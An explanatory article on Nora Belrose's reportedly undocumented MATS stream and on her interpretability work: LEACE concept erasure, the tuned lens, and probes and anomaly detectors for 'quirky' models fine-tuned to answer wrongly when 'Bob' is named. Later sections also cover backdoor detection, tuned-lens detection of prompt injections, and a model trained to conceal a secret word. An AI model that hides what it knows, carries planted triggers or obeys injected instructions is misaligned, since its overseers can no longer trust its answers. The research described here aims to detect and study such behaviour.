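# Nora Belrose's EleutherAI interpretability stream in the MATS program

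## How a MATS stream works and what is recorded of this one

Nora Belrose is a machine-learning researcher who leads work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, at EleutherAI, a non-profit research organisation that builds and studies openly released AI models. EleutherAI's *Staff* page still listed Belrose as head of interpretability in December 2026, on a team whose other members were David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. *Nora Belrose*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same post. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about ten to twelve weeks. Each mentor, or small group of mentors, runs a "stream", which consists of a research agenda and the few participants who work on it. MATS used to call these participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

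There is little public evidence that Belrose ran such a stream. No known MATS mentor list, stream page, scholar's profile or paper names Belrose as a MATS mentor, and no source confirms that any scholar belonged to the stream. It may still have existed, since several of MATS's lists are incomplete.

Belrose's research area uses a few ideas from linear algebra. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the activation and can be written as a vector h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on many such vectors to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers yes if the total, w·h + b, is above zero.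 If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover the property, though the model may not use it. An affine map multiplies h by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, Wh + b, which gives a new vector instead of a single score. Two of Belrose's methods, the tuned lens and LEACE, are affine maps. The tuned lens decodes each layer's activations as next-token predictions, according to *Nora Belrose*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. LEACE alters activations so that a linear probe can no longer find a chosen concept in them.

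### From application to extension

Mentors have to apply, as scholars do. For Summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied, and MATS ran the cohort with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. That was up from 15 mentors and 60 fellows in Summer 2023, according to MATS's page for that cohort. MATS planned to have 100 mentors and 120 fellows in Summer 2026.

The mentor has a large say in who joins the stream, though the way applications reach the mentor has changed several times. In the autumn of 2023, applicants for the winter cohort submitted separate work for each mentor, mostly by 17 November, and *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* warned them that many mentors set hard selection questions. An undated MATS page, *Concept-Based Interpretability*, gives examples of such questions. Stephen Casper asked for two answers of about 250 words, one proposing a project and the other criticising an active area of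 safety research. Erik Jenner asked for two longer answers, each of which would take about two hours to do well.

For Summer 2024, MATS required a general application before all this. Applicants who passed chose their streams in late March and only then received the mentors' problems, some of which required up to ten hours of work. Admissions decisions were due by mid-May. One applicant's account, *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (6.0 was the Summer 2024 cohort), describes a quick form, a wait of some weeks and later interviews. It also quotes Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored in many cohorts, saying his stream worked quite differently, with a demanding work task and no interviews.

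The order changed again for Winter 2026. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, from mid-2025, everyone filled in a short pre-application and then applied directly to at least one stream, with a coding screen or interviews if the stream required them. By Autumn 2026, applicants applied first to broad tracks, such as empirical research or biosecurity, and then to streams within those tracks. According to MATS, they then went through a central review, further tests that varied by stream, and final interviews. That cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December.

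Mentors differ on who chooses a scholar's project. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, Conmy, an interpretability researcher, talks through project ideas with scholars in the current stream. Lee Sharkey, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, preferred scholars to bring their own direction and made a written project proposal part of the selection.

For Summer 2024, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told scholars to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent messages on Slack. *Apply to MATS 7.0* gave the same minimum for Winter 2024-25, as has the program's later guidance. Some mentors offered more. Casper thought two or three meetings a week would be ideal.

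Research managers, who are MATS staff, do much of the rest. According to MATS's *Winter 2024* page, which covers the Winter 2023-24 cohort, the role began that winter, replacing a looser arrangement called Scholar Support. The managers held weekly check-ins with fellows and wrote structured reports for mentors. By Summer 2024 they were also meeting most mentors weekly and helping fellows with grant applications.

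Scholars submit a research plan midway through the program and present a talk or poster at a closing symposium. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that MATS alumni gave that cohort's plans a median grade of 76 out of 100, and the audience gave its presentations a median of 86. Just over half of those presentations featured interpretability research. The Summer 2025 symposium, on 22 August, had ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the fellows' projects.

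After the symposium, some scholars stay on for an extension, which lasted four months in Summer 2023 and two to four months in Summer 2024. Scholars who wanted to stay in 2024 needed the endorsement of MATS's executive, which usually deferred to the mentor. They also needed outside funding, so they had to write a grant application halfway through the main project. According to MATS's 2026 home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, the extension is now funded and lasts six to twelve months, and over 80% of fellows are admitted to it. During the main program, MATS also pays fellows $1,250 a week and gives them $2,000 a week for computing.

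### The record of Belrose's stream

A stream run this way tends to leave records, such as a mentor listing for applicants, selection questions, and former scholars' statements about whom they worked with. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud name their scholars on a page about their own MATS stream, with each scholar's cohort and in some cases the job that followed. MATS names Nanda as the mentor in its profile of Joseph Bloom, who is now at the UK AI Security Institute. No such records have turned up for Belrose, so this section cannot give a cohort, project, paper or later career for any scholar.

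How much this absence means depends on the cohort, and Summer 2024 is the hardest to judge. MATS counts about 40 mentors for that summer but lists only 17 on the cohort's page. Its home page in May 2024 listed 24, seven of them under interpretability: Nanda, Conmy, Sharkey, Turner, Casper, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Jessica Rumbelow. Together, the two lists contain 29 people. MATS's profile of Matthew Farr, a scholar from that summer, mentions two more mentors, Sahil K and Sophie Libkind. That leaves about nine mentors unnamed, and Belrose could be one of them.

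The papers from that summer suggest the opposite, though not decisively. Belrose is not an author of any of the 35 that MATS lists, although many are on Belrose's subjects, including several on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into parts a person might recognise) and one on erasing concepts. But a fellow's paper doesn't have to list the mentor as an author. Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow in that cohort, is the sole author of one of the 35.

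The best evidence for Winter 2024-25 is MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, which is undated but probably from that winter because it reviews what scholars did in 2024. It describes streams led by Nanda, Garriga-Alonso, Conmy, Sharkey, Nina Panickssery and Hidenori Tanaka, but none led by Belrose. This omission is stronger evidence than one from a general list, since an interpretability stream would naturally have appeared on this page. However, the page may not have been complete when MATS published it.

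The record for Winter 2023-24 is much clearer. MATS announced 17 mentors for that cohort and said the selection was final. It later put the total at 20 and mentioned two mentors missing from the announcement, Rumbelow and Jesse Hoogland, which leaves perhaps one unnamed. Belrose is not among the 19 named mentors, and was not among those MATS announced for Summer 2023, when there were only 15 in all.

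The records of later cohorts are less informative. By July 2025, MATS had confirmed 46 mentors for Winter 2026. Belrose was not among them, but MATS presented the list as current and could have added more names later. The Summer 2025 page gives the number of mentors but not their names. If Belrose did run a stream, it could most easily have gone unnoticed in Summer 2024 or Summer 2025.

### Why co-authors are not evidence of a stream

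Looking for MATS fellows among Belrose's co-authors does not fill the gap, as the cases of two Summer 2024 fellows, Alice Rigg and Jacob Drori, show.

MATS credits Rigg as a fellow on a paper about bilinear MLPs, a kind of network layer simple enough to analyse from its weights alone. Rigg wrote it with Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms, Jose Oramas and Sharkey. Pearce was a fellow in the same cohort and, according to his MATS profile, worked with Sharkey. MATS does not say there who mentored Rigg, although Sharkey is the obvious guess. Drori wrote a paper with Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jason Gross on networks trained to carry out the operations of mathematical groups, and MATS names no mentor in its entry for it. Belrose is not an author of either paper. If Rigg or Drori also has a paper with Belrose, it shows that the two worked together at some point, but not who mentored Rigg or Drori in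 the summer of 2024.

Links between MATS and EleutherAI are common, and they don't by themselves show that work came from Belrose's stream. Sharkey recalls that one collaboration from an earlier round of MATS came together through EleutherAI's interpretability channel. It led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, one of the works that made sparse autoencoders popular. MATS credits Cunningham as its fellow on that paper, but his mentor was Sharkey. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, co-wrote a 29-author review of open problems in the field, which MATS lists because another co-author, Joseph Miller, was a fellow. MATS also names EleutherAI among the organisations that have hired its alumni, so a former fellow who publishes with Belrose may be a colleague rather than someone she mentored.

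EleutherAI also has its own mentoring program, the *Summer of Open AI Research*, a five-week online program in which people with little research experience join a project under experienced researchers. Participants receive credit on work that may lead to publication, so a newcomer who shares a byline with an EleutherAI researcher could just as easily have come from this program as from MATS.

*Belrose, Nora*, a page in the machine-learning bibliography ML Anthology, lists five papers for 2025 and 2026. The first author of each is Paulo or Johnston, Belrose's two colleagues on the interpretability team. Some of the other co-authors were not on EleutherAI's staff list in December 2026, but the bibliography doesn't record how they became involved. Unless a scholar or MATS says otherwise, these papers are best treated as EleutherAI's research.

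## Erasing a concept and reading a layer: LEACE and the tuned lens

Belrose published LEACE and the tuned lens in 2023 with colleagues at EleutherAI and other institutions. Researchers can erase a concept with LEACE to check whether a model relies on it, and use the tuned lens to see how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

### When a linear probe can only guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A constant guess makes the same prediction for every activation, and the best one matches how common each class is. If 60% of sentences are in the past tense, it always gives "past" a probability of 0.6.

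"Better" here means a lower average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The proof requires a convex loss, as the usual ones are, which means the average penalty over a set of scores is never less than the penalty for their average. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's mean activation, so its average loss is at least what it would be if every activation equaled its class's mean. If the classes share one mean, this minimum is the loss of a constant guess, because the probe would give every activation the same score.

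The proof of the converse starts from the best constant guess, a probe with all its weights at zero. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's weights is proportional to the gap between that class's mean and the mean of everything else. If the means differ, a small step down the slope lowers the loss, so some linear probe does better than the constant guess.

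The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose each activation is a single number. In one class it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Both classes have a mean of zero, yet a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly. Ordinary training would not find that cut-off, because a constant guess has a lower loss.

### Building the eraser

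Equal class means are the same thing as zero covariance between the activation's entries and the class labels, and this second form leads directly to an eraser. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and C the matrix of covariances between their entries and the labels. An affine map Ph + b turns C into PC, so it erases the concept whenever PC = 0. Many maps do this, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, and it works in three steps:

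1. Whiten the activations: subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). Every direction now has a variance of one, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
2. Project out the directions that covary with the concept, which are the columns of Σ^(−1/2)C.
3. Undo the whitening: multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions removed in the second step, the whole eraser is

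r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

(Where some direction never varies, Σ has no inverse and a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)

Whitening makes the change to h minimal. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. The eraser has to remove the coordinates that covary with the concept, but the others can keep their original weights. Since they are uncorrelated with the removed ones, adjusting them could not make up for any of the loss. The result has the smallest mean squared change over the data of any affine map that erases the concept. The same eraser is optimal under any distance that comes from an inner product, so it does not change if a researcher cares more about some directions than others.

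A small example shows the saving. Take activations with two entries, (x1, x2), and two equally likely classes with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class the covariance matrix is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The gap between the means adds 1 to the overall variance of x1, so Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. With labels of −1 and 1, C is (1, 0), because only x1 covaries with the class. When C is a single column and μ is zero, the eraser simplifies to

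r(h) = h − C (CᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (CᵀΣ⁻¹C).

The fraction is x1 − 0.5·x2. LEACE subtracts this from x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, so it sends (x1, x2) to (0.5·x2, x2). Both classes now have mean (0, 0). The mean squared change is the variance of x1 − 0.5·x2, which is 2 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 1.75. Setting x1 to zero would also equalise the means, but the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE changes the data less because 0.5·x2 is the best linear estimate of x1 from x2, and x2 has the same mean in both classes.

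A common form of steering would also delete x1 here. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. To remove an unwanted behaviour, researchers often take the difference s between the mean activation with the behaviour and the mean without it, scale s to length one, and subtract the part of h that lies along s, which leaves h − (s·h)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this is LEACE when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. When Σ is the identity, whitening does nothing, and for a concept that is either present or absent, C points along s, so the eraser only has to remove that direction.

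Outside those conditions, the steering recipe still equalises the class means but changes the activations more than necessary, as in the example. Real activations are far from white, since a few directions often have much more variance than the rest. Gaintseva and colleagues also showed that doubling the amount LEACE subtracts reverses the covariance with the concept instead of removing it, which can swap a concept for its opposite.

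### Gender and parts of speech in language models

The LEACE team first tried the method on BERT, an older Google language model, using short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict gender from BERT's last layer no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap, across professions, between the profession classifier's accuracy for one gender and for the other also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084.

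Much of that gain disappeared when the team refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over the whole dataset, not within each profession, so it can't guarantee that a new classifier will treat male and female nurses alike.

A second experiment erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one BERT layer at a time to find out where the model relied on them. An earlier method, INLP, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still partly recover the parts of speech. With LEACE, the damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest at layer 11. With INLP, it was greatest at layer 6, but INLP deleted so much that it is hard to say how much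 of the damage came from losing parts of speech. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers, so how easily a probe can find a property at a layer is a poor guide to where the model depends on it.

LEACE removes so little that it can be used to erase a concept at every layer, which the team called concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on activations already edited at the earlier layers. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models in Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family. The table gives results for four of them in bits per byte of text, where lower means better prediction. SAL is an earlier eraser that ignores correlations between an activation's entries.

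| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the models depend heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The extent of that dependence is less certain, because three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, and losing parts of speech seems unlikely to do that by itself. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues asked for tests on much narrower concepts before anyone relied on scrubbing.

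### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

LEACE gives no protection against a nonlinear classifier. If one class clusters tightly around the shared mean and another spreads widely, such a classifier can separate them by distance from the mean. The LEACE team doubted that anyone could hide a concept from every possible nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the concept could be present in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

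An obvious next step is to equalise the classes' covariances as well as their means, which defeats any classifier that uses only the entries and their pairwise products. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for this, QLEACE, which Belrose derived. It uses a separate affine map for each class to give all the classes the same mean and covariance, chosen to keep the total change small. Lucia Quirke, also at EleutherAI, ran the experiments. They erased class information from image datasets and then trained new networks on what remained, partly to test the idea that networks learn simple statistics first. Their main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is larger when learning is slower.

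LEACE slowed learning in every architecture, though the networks could still learn from whatever linear erasure had left. QLEACE had inconsistent effects. On one normalised version of the CIFAR-10 images, the measure of learning difficulty for a simple feedforward network rose from 7.14 without erasure to 8.49 with LEACE and 11.41 with QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it rose from 5.09 to 5.20 with LEACE but fell to 1.67 with QLEACE, so the erased images were far easier to learn than the originals. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE uses an image's class to choose the map, and each map distorts the range of possible pixel values differently, which a flexible enough network can learn to recognise. A variant that applied one map to every image avoided this problem but left some of the quadratic information in place. Quirke and Belrose advised caution with all the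 quadratic methods and judged LEACE the reliable one.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) instead guides the erasure with a nonlinear probe, a small neural network trained to predict the concept. For each activation, it finds the direction of movement that would weaken the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited activations also vary, which is meant to protect other information in the activations. It then moves the activation a short step in the remaining direction and repeats the process, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

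They compared methods in 119 settings: three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) in each of 13 language models, and 40 facial attributes in an image model, each tested with two sets of properties to preserve. In the text settings, a new nonlinear probe trained after LEACE still predicted the concept 19.1 percentage points better, on average, than always guessing the most common class. Adding MANCE cut this to 1.5 points in the 38 of 39 text settings where accuracy on a property meant to be preserved fell by no more than one point. A version without the restriction on direction left 6 to 10 points. LEACE's results varied widely between concepts. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, while gender, which is closely tied to profession in the data, was the hardest to remove cleanly.

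These results are consistent with the LEACE team's doubts. Avitan and colleagues measured what one kind of small neural network could recover, and a stronger classifier might recover more. MANCE also took about eight minutes on a powerful GPU for the gender data, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. A linear guarantee with a quick formula is still useful, but it doesn't mean that the concept is gone.

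### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A language model produces its prediction in a fixed last step. It normalises the final activation and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied this step to the earlier layers of GPT-2 and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. This is the logit lens:

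LogitLens(h) = U · LayerNorm(h).

Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, so the logit lens in effect skips all the later updates. This works badly if the skipped updates don't average out to zero, or if later layers represent the same information along different directions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found signs of both problems. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the difference between Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters is 0.0068 bits by the same measure.

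The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate affine map at each layer ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the skipped updates, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those the last step expects. During training the model itself stays fixed. Only A_ℓ and b_ℓ change, so as to minimise the average of

KL(p_final ‖ p_lens),

the divergence between the model's final probabilities for the next token and the lens's. The true next token plays no part in this loss. Training a lens for every layer takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

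On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens throughout the network, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it removed most of the logit lens's bias. A tuned lens also works on fine-tuned versions of its model. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from the output of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, than a lens trained on Vicuna directly.

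### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

A probe trained on correct answers may work them out from clues that the model never uses. The tuned lens is trained on the model's own predictions instead, so training doesn't reward it for finding more than the model has. It could still reach those predictions differently from the model, for instance by using a feature that tends to occur alongside the one the later layers use.

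Belrose and colleagues ran two tests of whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. In the first, they searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions with the most influence on the lens, measured by how much its output changed when they replaced the activation's value along a direction with its average. They then made the same replacements in the model. The directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The second test, on Pythia 160M, swapped in values from a different text along the ten most influential directions and checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs shifted the same way. The shifts agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is decent evidence that the lens relies on features the model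 also uses. But both models are much smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, and the lens could use the same features without combining them in the same steps as the model.

The team also used the lens to detect prompt injections, inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Using the lens's predictions across the layers of Pythia 12B, they detected injections perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler check, based on how unusual the middle layer's activations were, did about as well on those five and was clearly worse than the lens on only one task.

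Later work has found the lens most useful for studying a model's predictions. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave models sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities. The lens's predictions from the early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The choice of training loss matters here. Since the lens had never been trained on the true probabilities, the better predictions must have come from the model, and later layers apparently made them worse. Results on uncertainty are weaker. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports that models tend to settle on wrong answers at later layers than right ones, but most of the correlations were below 0.3.

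For other purposes the older logit lens can be as good or better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of task. The logit lens identified the best layer, or nearly the best, for four kinds, and the tuned lens for one. The tuned lens's learned correction can mislead here because the model's ordinary last step decodes the added steering direction without that correction. The tuned lens also does poorly on images. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on four vision-language models and found that it made the activations for image patches slightly easier to interpret in one model and harder in the other three.

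The most serious criticism comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that matching the final output captures correlation rather than cause. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that when a model has to work out an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. For example, if a question requires a model to identify a country before naming its capital, the lens may show the capital at layers where the model is still representing the country. This tendency follows fairly directly from the loss, which rewards a lens for giving the answer as early as it can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly treats the lens as a guide to what a model is likely to predict rather than to what it is computing.

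Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but calculates the map instead of training it to match the output. The map measures how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's later activations, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement that groups similar activations, computes a map for each group, and combines the maps with weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. In their early tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

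## Finding what a model knows and what its features mean

The tuned lens tracks a model's prediction, so it is little help when the prediction can't be trusted. A model may give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one, for instance because its training rewarded it for copying people's mistakes. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, is the problem of getting the right answer out of the model. ELK matters most for questions that people can't check. Researchers can't label those questions to train a probe, so they have to train it on questions they can check and hope that it works on the rest.

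### Models that get things wrong for Bob

Testing this requires a model that has the right answer but reliably gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), with Belrose as senior author, built 96 such models by fine-tuning each of eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it uses the city's longitude instead of its latitude, which puts Cape Town in the north.

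A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to answer. Both fit the training data because the model answers truthfully for Alice. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so the team tested the probes on those.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). They then worked out how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probe had recovered:

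share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answers. The best method ran each question through the model twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fitted a logistic regression to both activations. Trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's, this probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the team trained it on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap.

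These averages cover a wide range. In the harder test, the same method recovered only 40% on science questions. On state capitals and book authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the share recovered means little. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers, perhaps because the model was by then preparing its output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judged only on the kind of questions the probe was trained on.

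Contrast-consistent search needs almost no labels, so it can train directly on Bob's hard questions. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when the team trained it on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they trained it on everything, even though being able to train on the hard questions should be an advantage.

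The approach assumes that a model is truthful on easy questions because it is tracking the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question with one mechanism that matches the truth only where people can check. A probe would then have no examples of the model tracking the truth to learn from, and their experiments don't test that case.

### Flagging unusual processing

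Mechanistic anomaly detection is less ambitious. It doesn't try to recover the right answer, only to flag when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version. They took the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, computed their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scored each new prompt x by its Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

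which is large when x is unlike the trusted examples. This told Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was missing.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed that shortcut by using 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The team trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with new names. A prompt counted as anomalous if it had a Bob-like name, even when Bob's rule gave the right answer. Detection usually became harder with more names, often much harder. The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors for eight of the ten tasks.

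| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The best detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic, but Llama's results on everything else were near chance. This was partly because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. It did learn to treat them differently on the population and sentiment questions, but detection still failed.

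The most successful detector compared the trusted prompts with the unlabelled test prompts and looked for directions in which the test activations varied unusually widely. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Detectors that used only trusted prompts reached at most 0.85 and 0.76. Checking whether the answer changed when the question was rephrased worked no better than guessing. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and they did well mainly where the average activations for the two kinds of name were far apart. They may have detected a general difference between the characters more than faulty reasoning.

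### How artificial the errors are

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test their detector on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a planted behaviour, because they say nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally without such tampering. The detector makes many small random changes to a model's weights and checks whether its loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. If not, the model is probably handling the new input differently. In language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, even where the model had been altered to hide the trigger from detectors that read activations. This is a clear improvement on those detectors, but it is little evidence of how well the method would detect errors that nobody planted.

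Some of the quirky models' errors do look natural. On the implication task, Bob says that two sentences contradict each other if the second contains a word like "not" or "never". Earlier researchers had found this pattern in the human-written data for the task, so a model could pick it up in ordinary training. But the quirky models learned their errors in an unnatural way. They saw correct and faulty answers side by side, sorted by name, and most learned through a small update to their weights that probably left their existing knowledge largely intact. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model. In ordinary training, no name marks the bad examples, and a model may never learn the right answer.

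So the recovery figures are good evidence that a probe can separate the truth from a model's output, but not good evidence of how often it would do so in practice. Johnston and colleagues call their planted errors "quite artificial" and warn that their detectors might do no better than chance on real tasks.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later tested a case a little closer to real concealment. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompt, so the model had to infer the word. Both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped recover it.

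### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to break activations into parts. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, it keeps only the k largest, often 32 or 64 out of tens of thousands. The decoder has one fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖². An older design sets only negative values to zero and keeps most latents at zero by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to their sum.

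Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each latent will respond to just one. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few latents. It doesn't measure whether a person can understand the latents or whether the model uses them.

### Having a language model explain the latents

An autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many to interpret by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a pipeline to automate the work, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They thank Jacob Drori, the MATS fellow discussed earlier, for helping to develop the scoring methods, but don't mention MATS.

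The pipeline first runs the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. It gives a language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and prompts it for a brief explanation. The explanation depends on which passages are chosen. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activations produced an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting broader explanation scored 0.93 instead of 0.74. For another latent, the strongest passages were clearly about food, while the wider sample led to a vague explanation about prepositions that scored barely above chance.

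To score an explanation, a second language model uses it to predict where the latent is active. In "detection", this scorer sees five passages at a time and says which of them should activate the latent. Here is one round with invented passages and results, for the explanation "words for baked goods":

| Passage (invented) | Latent active? | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| She sliced the loaf while it was warm | Yes | Yes |
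| A tray of croissants stood by the door | Yes | Yes |
| The guests toasted the couple | Yes | No |
| The committee postponed its vote | No | No |
| They had rice and lentils for dinner | No | No |

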